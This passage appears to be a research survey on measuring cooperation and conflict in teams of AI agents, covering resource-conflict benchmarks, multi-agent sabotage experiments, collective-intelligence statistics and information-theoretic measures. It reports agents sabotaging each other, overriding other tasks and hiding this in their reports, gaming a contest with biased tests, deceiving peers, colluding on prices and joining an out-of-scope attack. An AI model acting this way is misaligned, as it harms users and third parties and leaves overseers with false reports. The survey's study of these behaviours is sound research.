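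The merge-queue teams had the same weakness. When two fixes got in, the more valuable one went first in only 19 to 49% of cases, compared with 97 to 100% under a coordinator. Telling the agents the release manager's priorities and having a leader drop the last fix at the start raised the teams to 97% of the best possible value. Opus 5 teams did about as well without the leader once they knew the priorities.

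In the clinic, agents were too reluctant to displace patients who already had bookings. Sonnet 5 agents often offered urgent patients a place on a waiting list or sent them to the emergency department, and Opus 5 agents often booked them for a later day. Usually, at least one Opus 5 agent had all the information it needed to do better. The most effective instructions told agents to insist on a same-day visit, to act on what other callers reported, and to book before ending the call. With these instructions, success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 teams and 91.8% for Sonnet 5 teams, higher than the rates for coordinators that hadn't received them. A good agent in this environment has to undo somebody's booking, so simply counting undone bookings would make the reluctant agents look better.

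Paliskara and colleagues studied personal assistants and counted overrides, which are edits that go against a user's specific request. Depending on the model, 65 to 77% of team runs had at least one. Many of the agents that made these edits may not have known about the request. Another agent had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but it was in the ordering agent's context in only 47 to 67% of runs. Ordering agents that had the request in context honoured it 56 to 68% of the time, compared with 19 to 36% for those that didn't.

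The researchers reran the failed runs with various fixes. Letting only a leader check out worked no better than a plain rerun. A leader helps when nobody is setting priorities, but not when an agent acts before reading its messages. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages rescued 73.1% of failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 45.5% for a plain rerun, and 62.3% of failed Sonnet 5 runs, compared with 30.3%. Adding notes on individual lines of the order and acknowledgements from their owners raised the rates to 78.9% and 72.0%, although the margins of error overlap.

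### Taking what another task is using

*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how often agents that find a resource in use push the other task aside instead of waiting or asking. It contains 268 cases in which an existing task holds something that the agent's new task needs, such as memory, a file or a meeting room. To exclude failures unrelated to scarcity, the researchers included a case only if the new task works when the resource is free, runs into trouble while the existing task holds it, and works again once the resource is released.

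Across 17 models, 44.5% of runs ended with the new task complete and the existing one broken, according to automatic checks on both tasks. Some of that damage could have been accidental. A separate model read the record of each run and found deliberate interference in 57.1%, including attempts that failed. In one run, an agent that needed a room for a client meeting cancelled another team's recurring meeting and reported only that the booking had succeeded. In 31.9% of successful takeovers, the agent's final report mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it.

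The existing task was often an ordinary program, which couldn't bargain or retaliate, so these rates measure an agent's readiness to obstruct rather than a conflict between agents. They also depend on the agent having something to gain, since an agent in ClashBench obstructs another task to finish its own. In *The Energy Society* (2026), by contrast, agents competed for jobs that gave them energy, and could spend a little energy to make a job worthless to anyone who attempted it. Only one agent did this, four times in total.

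### Three agents and one program

In Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, agents could respond when another agent interfered with their work. Three copies of one model had four hours to rewrite the same program, each in a different language from the other two. They didn't know about each other at first. The program could end up in only one of the three languages, so at most one agent could carry out its instructions. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model.

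All the models quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. Agents disabled each other's access, repeatedly shut down each other's programs, and disguised their own work as someone else's. Their instructions did conflict, but their belief that the others were hostile was false and made matters worse.

Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four categories. A run ended by force if one agent locked out the others, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, or by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The fourth category was for runs that never settled.

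Outcomes differed greatly between models. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, and Sonnet 5 had the next-highest share, according to a reader's summary on LessWrong, *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were the most combative. About 60% of their runs ended by force, according to Business Insider, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions Soon Tried to Sabotage Each Other*, and dozens more never settled. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours. Sonnet 5's high rank shows that truces don't simply increase with a model's general ability.

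In many of the successful runs, agents removed their hostile code, explained that their instructions conflicted, and asked for a person to step in. Anthropic doesn't separately report how often agents asked for this. That rate would be useful, because asking for a person is the only one of these outcomes that returns the decision to the people who gave the instructions.

The word "truce" also covers some much less satisfactory endings. In some Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 runs, one agent won by force and later restored the others' access. Anthropic counts these runs as truces in its chart, so a truce rate of 98% doesn't mean that force was rare. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the conflict with a contest over which programming language produced the fastest program. In one of these, the agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust.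 It won, and the other two agents gave up on their users' instructions without anyone asking those users.

### Indicators of obstruction and settlement

An observer can calculate four indicators from records like these.

| Indicator | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Obstruction rate | Actions that undo or block another agent's work without consent, divided by all actions |
| Cost to the group | 1 minus the team's result divided by a coordinator's result |
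| Time to settlement | Time from the first obstruction until obstruction stops |
| Remaining conflict | Obstruction that returns when the settlement no longer restrains the agents, and instructions that agents abandoned to reach it |

The obstruction rate has to exclude accidental collisions, which are common among coding agents, so an observer needs evidence of what the agent knew and whether the other agent consented. Paliskara and colleagues had a model judge consent but didn't check its judgements against people's. The rate also depends on how active the agents are. Sonnet 5's low number of takeovers is less impressive because only a tenth of the agents in its largest teams did anything. It would be fairer to divide the number of obstructions by the number of times an agent finds another in its way. ClashBench comes close to this, because every case contains a conflict.

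Some obstruction can't be measured by counting blocked actions. In *Trilemma* (2026), personal agents must divide the work on a project, but their users' private preferences make it impossible to fill every role. Some agents protected their user's preference by giving the others misleading reasons for avoiding a task, although nobody had told them to deceive. Others refused the task and declined to explain. To detect such deception, an observer would have to compare what agents said with what they knew, as in the tests of information sharing.

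In the Opus 5 results, the group's loss is 53% for the shared budget, 12% for the merge queue and 16% for the clinic. These figures include losses from inactivity and poor judgement, so they are not estimates of the damage done by conflict. They also depend on the standard of comparison. With the shared budget, the team's loss rises to 70% when measured against the best possible value, because the Opus 5 coordinator achieved only 64% of that value. *Draining the Energy Commons* raises the same question of which standard to use in commons games, where it should be an outcome that the group could sustain.

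A group average also hides which agents are worst off. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) measures each agent's slowdown relative to running alone. If a job takes 10 minutes alone and 30 minutes alongside others, its slowdown is 3. To measure how evenly benefits are shared, Paliskara and colleagues use the Jain index, (Σᵢ *x*ᵢ)² / (*n* Σᵢ *x*ᵢ²), where *x*ᵢ is how much of the achievable result user *i* gets. The index is 1 if all *n* users do equally well and 1/*n* if one user gets everything. Like the equality measure in GovSim, it can be high when everyone does badly.

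Runs that never settle have no time to settlement. Leaving them out would make Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 look quicker than they were, so an observer should record those runs as lasting at least four hours and compare medians instead of averages. An agent can lock out its rivals faster than it can negotiate with them, so a short time isn't always a good sign. Anthropic makes the related point that more capable models can take forceful action sooner.

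### Conflict under restraint

A group of agents can have a low obstruction rate because something restrains it, just as worker honeybees lay few eggs while other workers police them. A collective alignment score calculated from the agents' instructions can help reveal this, because the score doesn't depend on how the agents behave. The three agents rewriting one program still had incompatible instructions after a truce, so their score would be as low as before.

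Xie and colleagues varied the agents' instructions while keeping their need for the resource the same. Telling some agents to avoid affecting existing tasks made takeovers less common but did not end them, while giving others explicit permission to stop local processes made takeovers more common. The changes in the rate therefore came from what the agents thought they were allowed to do. A low rate under the protective instruction would be poor evidence of how the same agents would behave without it.

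How agents are restrained affects what an observer can learn from their behavior. If only a leader has the tools to change jobs, the other agents can't take over anything, so a count of zero takeovers doesn't show what they would do if they could. If there is only an adviser, the agents have the tools themselves, so a low count is better evidence that they accept the arrangement. Software can also limit conflict between agents. Duru, the system in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, monitors each agent's slowdown and uses it to decide whose requests to process next. This can make sharing fairer, but the agents still need more than the machines can supply at once, and they would compete again if someone switched Duru off.

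An experimenter could test a truce by replacing the agents with fresh copies that have the same instructions but don't know about the agreement. If the sabotage starts again, the truce had been preventing it, and the agents' instructions still conflict. The experimenter could then show the copies a record of the truce and see whether they keep to it. Even if they do, the underlying conflict remains until the three principals, who want different languages, agree on one.

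## Does the group achieve more than its members working apart?

Honest messages, clean merges and truces matter to a principal mainly because they help a group get more done. Researchers can also directly measure how much the group gets done. Psychologists give many groups the same varied set of tasks and look for a general ability that some groups have more of than others. Computer scientists more often compare one group's results with what the same agents achieve working apart.

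### A general ability of groups

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern as a general factor of intelligence. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues proposed that groups have a comparable ability, the collective-intelligence factor. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) describes how researchers look for it. Groups of two to six people spend an hour or two on five to ten joint tasks, such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, unscrambling words and planning a shopping trip. The researchers correlate the groups' scores on each task with those on every other task. They then use factor analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between groups.

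In the simplest version of the method, if there are *k* tasks and every pair of tasks has the same correlation *r*, the first factor explains this share of the variation:

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

If five tasks are unrelated, the first factor still explains 20% of the variation in scores, so that share is no evidence of a general ability. If every pair of tasks has a correlation of 0.3, the share rises to 44%. Woolley and colleagues looked for a first factor that explains 30 to 50% of the variation, and at least twice as much as the next factor. The factor also had to measure something other than the members' average intelligence.

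They found such a factor in two experiments with 192 groups. According to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025), it explained 43 to 44% of the variation. It also correlated with the groups' performance on a separate task, computerised checkers in the first experiment (0.52) and architectural design in the second (0.28). It correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (about 0.15). Groups scored higher when their members took more equal turns in conversation and were better at reading other people's emotions.

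*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence. The best predictor of a group's score was how its members worked together, followed by their individual skill and then the make-up of the group. This order is encouraging for measuring cooperation, because if individual skill had been the best predictor, the factor would mostly have measured the ability of the individual members.

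Other psychologists doubt that the factor exists. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples with 487 groups and concluded that the data did not show one factor explaining much of the variation across a wide range of tasks. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) published a reply, *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. Woolley and Malone also took part in the 2021 pooled analysis, which has nearly three times as many groups as Crede and Howardson's reanalysis. The larger sample doesn't answer a second criticism, which concerns who has reproduced the factor. Rowe and colleagues reviewed the attempts and found that all those by Woolley or her co-authors had succeeded, while all the independent ones had failed at least in part.

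The table uses figures from their review. The third row is from *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* (2014), a study by Woolley and others of groups that could communicate only by typing. The last two rows are from independent studies, one of online groups by Barlow and Dennis and one from Rowe's doctoral thesis.

| Study | Groups | Tasks | Share explained by first factor | Share if tasks were unrelated | Correlation with a separate task |
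|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woolley, first experiment | 40 | 5 | 43% | 20% | 0.52 |
| Woolley, second experiment | 152 | 10 | 44% | 10% | 0.28 |
| Text-only groups | 36 | 8 | 41% | 13% | – |
| Barlow and Dennis | 86 | 3 | 42% | 33% | 0.07 |
| Rowe | 29 | 5 | 41% | 20% | 0.10 |

The first factor explains about the same share of the variance in all five studies, but this means less in Barlow and Dennis's study, which used only three tasks. The independent studies differ most from Woolley's in the last column, where their factor predicts almost nothing. Barlow and Dennis conclude in *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* that a group's performance depends more on what the task requires and how members communicate than on members' intelligence.

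Across eight samples, Rowe and colleagues found that the factor had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on separate tasks, accounting for about 7% of the variation. Members' average intelligence had a correlation of only 0.06 in the studies that also measured it, but three earlier meta-analyses of group performance had put that correlation at 0.28. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably, so it is still unclear whether the factor predicts anything that average intelligence doesn't.

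One factor may also be too few to describe collective intelligence. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) find that data from the 22 studies fit a model with three lower-level factors, for collective memory, attention and reasoning. In *High-performing teams*, a study of 85 students by Rowe, Hattie and Munro, two factors fitted the data better than one.

### What the method needs from AI groups

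Factor analysis depends on differences between groups. Groups of people differ because their members do, but teams made of copies of one model, with the same instructions and tools, differ only by chance. A team that was lucky on one task is no more likely than the others to be lucky on the next, so the correlations between tasks would be close to zero and no factor would appear, however well the teams worked. The differences can also be very small. When Anthropic asked agents to write short stories, without suggesting a subject, several agents in different runs called their first one "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

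Chance can also hide real differences. Suppose real differences between teams make up a tenth of the variation in scores on each task and luck makes up the rest. Even if teams' abilities on different tasks were perfectly correlated, their scores would correlate at only 0.1. With five tasks, the first factor would then explain 28% of the variation, just below the range that Woolley and colleagues looked for. Experimenters can reduce the effect of luck by running every team many times on each kind of task and averaging the scores, which is much easier with programs than with people.

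Experimenters could also make teams differ by building them from different models. A stronger model will probably do better at most tasks whether it works alone or in a team, so the factor might only measure how good the models are. To check, experimenters would have to measure how well each model does alone on the same tasks, and see whether the factor still predicts anything after allowing for this. They could also keep the model the same and vary the arrangement, such as who can message whom or whether anyone is in charge. A factor would then mean that some arrangements work better in general. It is far from certain that any do, since adding a leader helped Paliskara and colleagues' agents share a computing budget but didn't help their personal assistants place an order correctly.

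### Two million agents and very few replies

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, used a simpler definition, under which a group has collective intelligence if it does better than its best member would alone. They tested Moltbook, a social network where more than two million AI agents post and comment without anyone assigning them tasks. The researchers' own agents posed as ordinary members and posted three kinds of problem. The hardest were questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many subjects. The next hardest were school-level maths problems, with the necessary facts scattered among several comments. The easiest task only required an agent to read the last number in a thread and post the next one.

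| Task | Posts | Posts that got a reply | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 2,158 | 35 | 3 discussions |
| Maths with scattered facts | 103 | 10 | 11 of 17 comments |
| Counting | 50 | 15 | 6 of 17 comments |

Working alone, GPT-5.2 correctly answered 7.0% of the exam questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%, compared with 0.14% for the discussions on Moltbook. Nearly all of this difference comes from questions that got no replies. On the 35 questions that got replies, the discussions reached three right answers and the two models five and seven, a difference too small to support much of a conclusion. However, 76.5% of the replies were superficial or irrelevant. Giving nine models the discussions as extra reading, with explicit answers removed, improved the results of three, worsened those of five and made no difference to one.

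On the maths problems, 11 of the 12 comments that attempted a solution were right, so agents could combine other agents' facts when they tried. They seldom tried, which may explain the group's poor result. Nothing obliged them to try, and an agent that ignores a stranger's exam question may be doing what its principal wants. In Queller and Strassmann's scheme, these agents are a simple group with little cooperation, and making the group larger does not change that.

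Beating the best member is also an incomplete standard because it doesn't account for the resources the group uses. If all two million agents had answered every question, the discussions would have contained far more right answers simply because there would have been far more attempts.

### Why the budgets have to match

Suppose an agent gets 60% of questions right, and its mistakes are independent of other agents' mistakes. If three such agents answer without reading each other's work, their majority vote is right 65% of the time, and at least one of them is right 94% of the time. So a team of three such agents that scores 65% does better than one agent but gains nothing from working together.

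Many reported gains don't show whether a group achieves more than its members would working apart. In Anthropic's internal tests in 2025, a research system in which one agent directs several others did 90.2% better than a single agent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*. Such systems also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The improvement may have come partly from the agents' division of labour and partly from the extra computation, and these figures don't show how much each contributed.

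An equal-budget comparison gives the same total computation to the group and to the agents working apart. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose it as the standard for the whole field and define the collaboration gain as

Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S

where Φ_M is the group's performance and Φ_S is the best that a single agent can achieve with the group's entire budget. A Γ of 1 means that the group does no better than a well-funded individual, and anything above 1 is a gain from collaboration. If the budgets in CooperBench had been equal, GPT-5.5 pairs would have had a Γ of 51/56, or 0.91.

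Γ depends on how we choose the single-agent baseline and how we score performance. Nobody knows the best that a single agent can do, so the baseline is the best result anyone has found, and Γ can fall when someone discovers a better way to use one agent. If we score by percentage correct, going from 50% to 75% gives a Γ of 1.5 and going from 90% to 95% gives 1.06, although both improvements halve the number of mistakes.

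### Three levels of gain

He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, made the comparison stricter. They divide the number of tokens a group used by the average cost of one agent working alone. This gives *n*, the number of independent agents that the same budget would pay for. Then they check whether the group beats three opponents in turn:

- one agent;
- a majority vote of *n* independent agents;
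- a perfect judge, who picks the right answer whenever at least one of the *n* agents has it.

A perfect judge picks a right answer whenever at least one of *n* independent agents gives one. If *p* is an agent's chance of getting a particular question right, the judge's accuracy is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ over all the questions. No other way of choosing among the independent answers can be more accurate. A group that beats the judge must have found right answers that none of the independent agents found.

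The results below are for groups of four agents running on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. In GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, every agent sees the whole question. In HiddenBench, each agent has only some of the facts. In DocSweep, the answer is spread across more documents than any one agent can read in full.

| Task | Arrangement | *n* | Group | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
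| GPQA-Diamond | Two-round debate | 4.2 | 89.9% | 94.8% |
| HiddenBench | Two-round debate | 8.8 | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| HiddenBench | Agents forward only their facts | 6.2 | 95.9% | 64.9% |
| DocSweep | Agents organise themselves | 4.9 | 20.0% | 17.4% |
| DocSweep | Three assigned readers and one agent to combine their findings | 4.6 | 93.0% | 17.1% |

Groups gained a lot when each agent had something the others lacked. When every agent had the same information, three established collaboration methods did not beat even a majority vote on any of six benchmarks, and the messages mostly repeated what the recipient already knew. The gain also depended on what agents sent. In HiddenBench debates, agents sent conclusions drawn from partial facts, and recipients often adopted those conclusions in place of the facts they were missing.

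The size of the gain depends on what the lone agents know. In HiddenBench, each independent agent has the same partial facts as one member of the group, so few of their answers are right, and even a perfect judge choosing among them scores only 64.9%. The group scores 95.9%, which is 1.48 times as high. But He and colleagues also gave a single agent all the facts and the same budget, and it scored 94.2%, which reduces the ratio to 1.02. The 1.48 ratio is the right one if the facts have to stay with separate agents, perhaps because they belong to different principals. If one agent could have had all the facts from the start, the fair ratio is 1.02, and the group gained almost nothing.

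Reporting accuracy without token use can also make a poor arrangement look good. In another HiddenBench experiment, each agent could read only one message but could give this allowance to another agent. In about a third of runs, one agent became a hub by collecting enough allowances to read everything, though nobody had told the agents to organise themselves this way. Accuracy was 68%, compared with 50% for groups that couldn't transfer allowances. However, each group used as many tokens as 21 independent agents would have, about two thirds of them on negotiating and waiting. When the researchers gave one agent all the allowances at the start, accuracy was 86% with about half the tokens. Only one of the six models they tried formed hubs at all often.

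Cooperation can improve with training. The researchers trained a smaller Qwen model on the parts of its group's discussions that passed an automatic check, then repeated the process with the improved model. Over five generations, the group's accuracy on hidden-profile tasks rose from 51% to 89%, and the computation it used fell from the equivalent of 13.9 independent agents to 7.9. An agent working alone still got less than 18% right, so the group had become better at pooling facts. The researchers also used these tasks to choose between candidate models, so the final accuracy is probably a little too high. On planning problems, the group improved from 61% to 95%, partly because the individual agents became more skilled, with their first drafts going from 37% to 67% correct.

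A group score doesn't show how much each agent contributed. One way to measure this is the Shapley value, which averages what an agent adds to the result when it joins the group, across every order in which the agents could join. He and colleagues trained groups of four agents to find contradictions in a collection of documents. When all four received the same reward for the team's result, they reported more contradictions, but the share of correct reports fell from 33% to 15%. When each agent's reward depended mostly on its Shapley value, the share rose to 58%. Sharing a reward gave the agents identical goals but did not make them careful contributors.

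### How many agents a team is worth

Agents that always give the same answer add nothing to a vote. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, estimate how many independent agents a team is worth. They took the title from Maximilien Ringelmann, a French engineer whose 1913 study reported that people exert less effort each as their group grows. Their formula for effective team size comes from survey statistics:

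*N*_eff = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

ρ measures how alike the agents' answers are, from 0 if the agents are independent to 1 if they always agree. Thirty agents are equivalent to 7.7 independent ones if ρ is 0.1, but only 1.9 if ρ is 0.5.

Bertalanič and Fortuna describe how ρ, the similarity of the agents' answers, changes with team size *N* by setting it equal to *cN*^(−β), and they estimate *c* and β from experiments. If β is 0, the answers stay equally alike at every size, and the team can never be worth more than 1/*c* agents. If β is between 0 and 1, each extra agent adds something, but less than the one before. If β is 1 or more, the team's effective size eventually grows in proportion to the number of agents. Estimates from teams of up to five agents predicted the results of teams of up to 30 with an average error of 5 to 12%, depending on the model.

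In the main experiment, up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model, answered questions and then revised their answers twice. When agents could read each other's answers, the ceiling was about 1.2 agents on two sets of multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on arithmetic problems. In one control condition, each agent saw its own previous answer, and in the other, it saw answers to other questions. In both control conditions, 30 agents were worth about six on the arithmetic problems.

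The extra diversity made little difference to accuracy. On the arithmetic problems, all the teams rose from about 10% correct to between 26 and 28%, whether or not the agents had read anything useful. They improved because they revised their answers. This is a problem for He and colleagues' method too, because their independent agents each answer once. A lone agent that uses the same budget to revise its work might do better than a perfect judge choosing among first attempts. But revision can't supply missing facts, so this objection doesn't apply to the HiddenBench results.

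Mixing three model families raised the ceilings on effective team size to about 1.9 and 1.8 on the multiple-choice questions and 2.9 on the arithmetic. But effective team size measures redundancy, which is a poor guide to cooperation. Ten agents count as one whether they all find the right answer or all make the same mistake. Stronger models therefore tend to score lower. A reasoning model that got 87% of one set of questions right alone had an effective team size of 1.02 when five copies debated.

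### Rating one member

A group's result also doesn't show whether a particular model is a good teammate. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark, which has 240 tasks covering eight aspects of teamwork, such as sharing information, taking initiative and handling conflict. The model attempts each task first alone with all the facts, then in a team where nothing goes wrong, and finally in a team where a scripted colleague causes trouble. The model's score counts only tasks it can solve alone, which separates teamwork from general ability more cleanly than comparing whole groups does.

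The best of 18 models, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 76.6 out of 100 at its default setting and 82.2 when it reasoned longer. Every model lost between 20 and 47 points when its colleague caused trouble. Models with nearly the same general capability differed by up to 11 points, so capability alone doesn't determine how well a model works with others.

The eight scores don't all rise together, so a single average hides differences between them. In the conflict tasks, a colleague on the model's own side pushes for a larger share and threatens to leave. The five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reached the best deal for the team only 14% of the time. They averaged 16 on these tasks, while the other 13 models averaged 23. The highest score, 53, went to a model that came second to last overall. Part of the reason may be that a model gets half marks for refusing to give in, even if it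 never finds a good deal.

To score well on some of the tasks, a model must go against its teammates by refusing unsafe shortcuts and reporting a colleague who falsifies results. The flagship models nearly always did both. Wu and colleagues give a contrasting example from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test cooperated with each other but failed the people they were working for. The agents found a way to communicate and joined an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, even though they recognised that this was outside their task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, attributed this partly to "a general inclination to help their 'peers'".

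### A bug search and a proof

Large projects are strong evidence of what groups of agents can do, but weak evidence that they achieve more by working together. In August 2026, Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source programs and review each other's findings. The agents, running on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents working independently found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, about a third as many per token.

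The independent agents, however, were told to search only certain core parts of each program, while the group could look anywhere. About half the flaws the group found were outside those parts. When Anthropic counted only flaws in the core parts, the two methods cost about the same per flaw. The group's advantage may therefore have come from its freedom to choose where to search, which independent agents could have had too. A matched baseline would give independent agents the same 27 million tokens and let them search anywhere.

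Some evidence suggests that the agents benefited from working as a group. They built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so each method found flaws the other missed. But two independent searches with different instructions might also have had little overlap.

The 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 28.7 hours. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes the original September 2026 project, in which dozens of agents took a little under two weeks and used about six billion output tokens. The larger team used a third as many tokens, and its proof was a seventh as long. But it also ran on a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to work through and 47 lemmas (smaller results) that the original team had already proved. The original team, in turn, had a researcher directing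 it and a platform built for such proofs, which the larger team lacked. Because of these differences, we can't tell from the two runs what the extra agents contributed. Measuring that would require running smaller teams with the same model, lemmas and token budget.

One comparison from the earlier project does concern how the agents were organised. Martin and colleagues report that the project's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of each other's work and stopped working together effectively. Moving to the specialised platform, which kept a shared map of proved and unproved statements, solved the problem.

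Matching token budgets also does not account for how long the work takes. If all 1,000 agents worked throughout, they put in a total of 28,700 hours, which would take one agent more than three years. Even if a single agent could produce the same proof with the same number of tokens, making Γ equal to 1, a principal who wanted the proof this week would have good reason to use the team.

### Gains and the conflict axis

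A gain at equal budget comes closer to measuring cooperation than counts of messages or merges do, but it works only when the task gives agents a reason to cooperate. Agents that all have the same information gain little by talking, however willing they are to help, so a Γ of 1 on such a task doesn't show that the group is uncooperative.

Gains are much less informative about conflict. Suppose that independent agents can complete 100 jobs on a given budget. With the same budget, one team also completes 100 because its members never interact. Another team could complete 140 by dividing the work well, but completes only 100 because its members obstruct each other. Both teams have a Γ of 1, though the first has no conflict and the second has a lot. An ordinary coordination failure could reduce the second team's output by the same amount without any conflict.

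A large gain from working as a group doesn't rule out conflict. In Paliskara and colleagues' study, teams usually scored higher in runs where some agents took over other users' jobs, which left those users worse off.

A group can also gain at the expense of outsiders. In one of Anthropic's experiments, between three and eight agents sold the same product, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. With no channel, they used a public price list to match each other's prices to the penny. The sellers cooperated despite their competing interests, and their customers paid more as a result, but this would look like excellent teamwork if judged only by joint profits.

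## Does the group carry information that no member carries alone?

In the equal-budget tests, groups gained most when each agent had something that the others lacked. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication, provides a precise way to separate what only one agent knows, what several agents all know, and what emerges only from combining them. Some researchers treat the last kind as the mark of a real collective. They can look for it using only a record of what the agents did, which software agents produce automatically, so these measures are easy to apply. But because the measures leave out what the agents want, it is hard to use them to tell cooperation from conflict.

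### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

The basic quantity is mutual information, which researchers also use to measure signalling between agents. It is the amount by which knowing one thing, *X*, reduces uncertainty about another, *Y*:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)

Here *H*(*Y*) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of *Y*, and *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the uncertainty left for someone who knows *X*. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, so an agent that has seen the result has 1 bit of information about it, and one that hasn't seen it has none.

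Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, splits the information that two agents have about an outcome into four parts. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, recommend it as a common standard for AI research:

*I*(*X*₁, *X*₂; *Y*) = redundant + unique to agent 1 + unique to agent 2 + synergistic

Either agent could supply the redundant part, but the synergistic part is available only from both together. Each agent alone provides the redundant part plus its own unique part. In the table, each agent has one random bit, and the amounts are in bits. The two bits are independent except in the second row.

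| Outcome | Agent 1 alone | Agent 2 alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the two bits differ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A bit that both agents have copied | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The pair of bits | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Whether both bits are 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 |

The first outcome is the exclusive-or of the two bits. As in the earlier case of the ordered and delivered connectors, neither agent alone knows anything about the outcome, but together they can determine it, so all of the information is synergistic. In the second row, all of the information is redundant. Riedl and Rosas point out that redundancy makes a group robust, because the answer survives if one agent crashes. In the connector case, all information about the outcome is lost if either agent crashes.

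The two agents in the connector case have 1 bit of synergistic information even if they refuse to talk. Synergy about an outside fact therefore measures how knowledge is spread among the agents, and so how much they could gain by sharing it. Hidden-profile tests check whether they do share it. To study a group's behaviour, researchers usually measure synergy about the group's own next actions instead.

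### Rival definitions of redundancy

An observer can measure three amounts of information (agent 1's, agent 2's and the joint amount), but the decomposition has four unknown parts. In the first two rows of the table this doesn't matter, because no part can be negative and only one solution fits. In the other rows, the observer has to define one of the parts before calculating the rest. A common choice, minimum mutual information, sets redundancy to the smaller of the two agents' individual amounts.

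The problem with this choice, shown in the third row, is that two agents that know entirely different things can appear to overlap. Suppose one agent knows whether a software library's licence is suitable, the other knows whether the library works with the database, and the outcome is the pair of facts. The natural answer is that each agent has 1 unique bit. Under minimum mutual information, however, they have 1 redundant bit because both have the same amount of information. That leaves no unique information and 1 bit of synergy.

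In the fourth row, the amount of synergy depends on the definition. Minimum mutual information gives 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas work through the same case with a definition based on privacy and get 0.31 bits of synergy. This definition counts only what someone could reveal about the outcome without revealing anything about either agent's bit. For example, someone could announce whether the two bits differ. If the bits differ, they can't both be 1, but nobody learns which agent has the 1.

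Both figures are calculated correctly. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that some requirements behind the rival definitions are incompatible, so no definition is best for every purpose. A claim such as "the group has 0.5 bits of synergy" is therefore incomplete unless it names the definition. Riedl and Rosas sensibly advise researchers to report a second measure that can disagree with the first, and to check their software on simple cases like those in the table.

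A full decomposition is infeasible for six or more agents because the number of parts grows so fast with group size. Researchers therefore usually calculate synergy for every pair or triplet and summarise the results, which can miss synergy that exists only among larger sets.

### A score that penalises agreement

One way to avoid the full decomposition is to compare the whole group with its members. Let *V* be some signal that describes the group, such as its total output, let *V*′ be the same signal one step later, and let *X*ₖ be the present state of agent *k*. The whole-minus-parts score is

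Ψ = *I*(*V*; *V*′) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ; *V*′)

A positive score means the group's signal predicts its own future better than the members' separate predictions added together. Suppose each agent's bit is random, but whether the number of 1s is odd or even never changes within a run. No single agent's bit gives any information about whether that number is odd or even, so the score is 1 bit.

Suppose *n* agents all hold perfect copies of one bit that persists from step to step. The group's signal is that bit, so it predicts its own future perfectly and contributes 1 bit to the score. Each agent's copy predicts that future equally well, and the formula subtracts 1 bit for every agent. The score is therefore 1 − *n*, or −9 for ten agents. Complete agreement counts as no emergence, and the score falls as the group grows.

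The penalty can also hide synergy. If ten agents share a bit, as in the second example, and each also has a private bit that behaves as in the first, the group's signal carries 2 bits, one of them synergistic. But the formula subtracts 10 and gives −8. Riedl and Rosas therefore treat a negative score as inconclusive. They also argue that clones can supply only redundant information, a serious limitation for teams of AI agents, many of which consist of copies of one model. This argument applies only when the copies are also in the same state, because copies can differ in what they have read and done.

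### Ten agents and a hidden number

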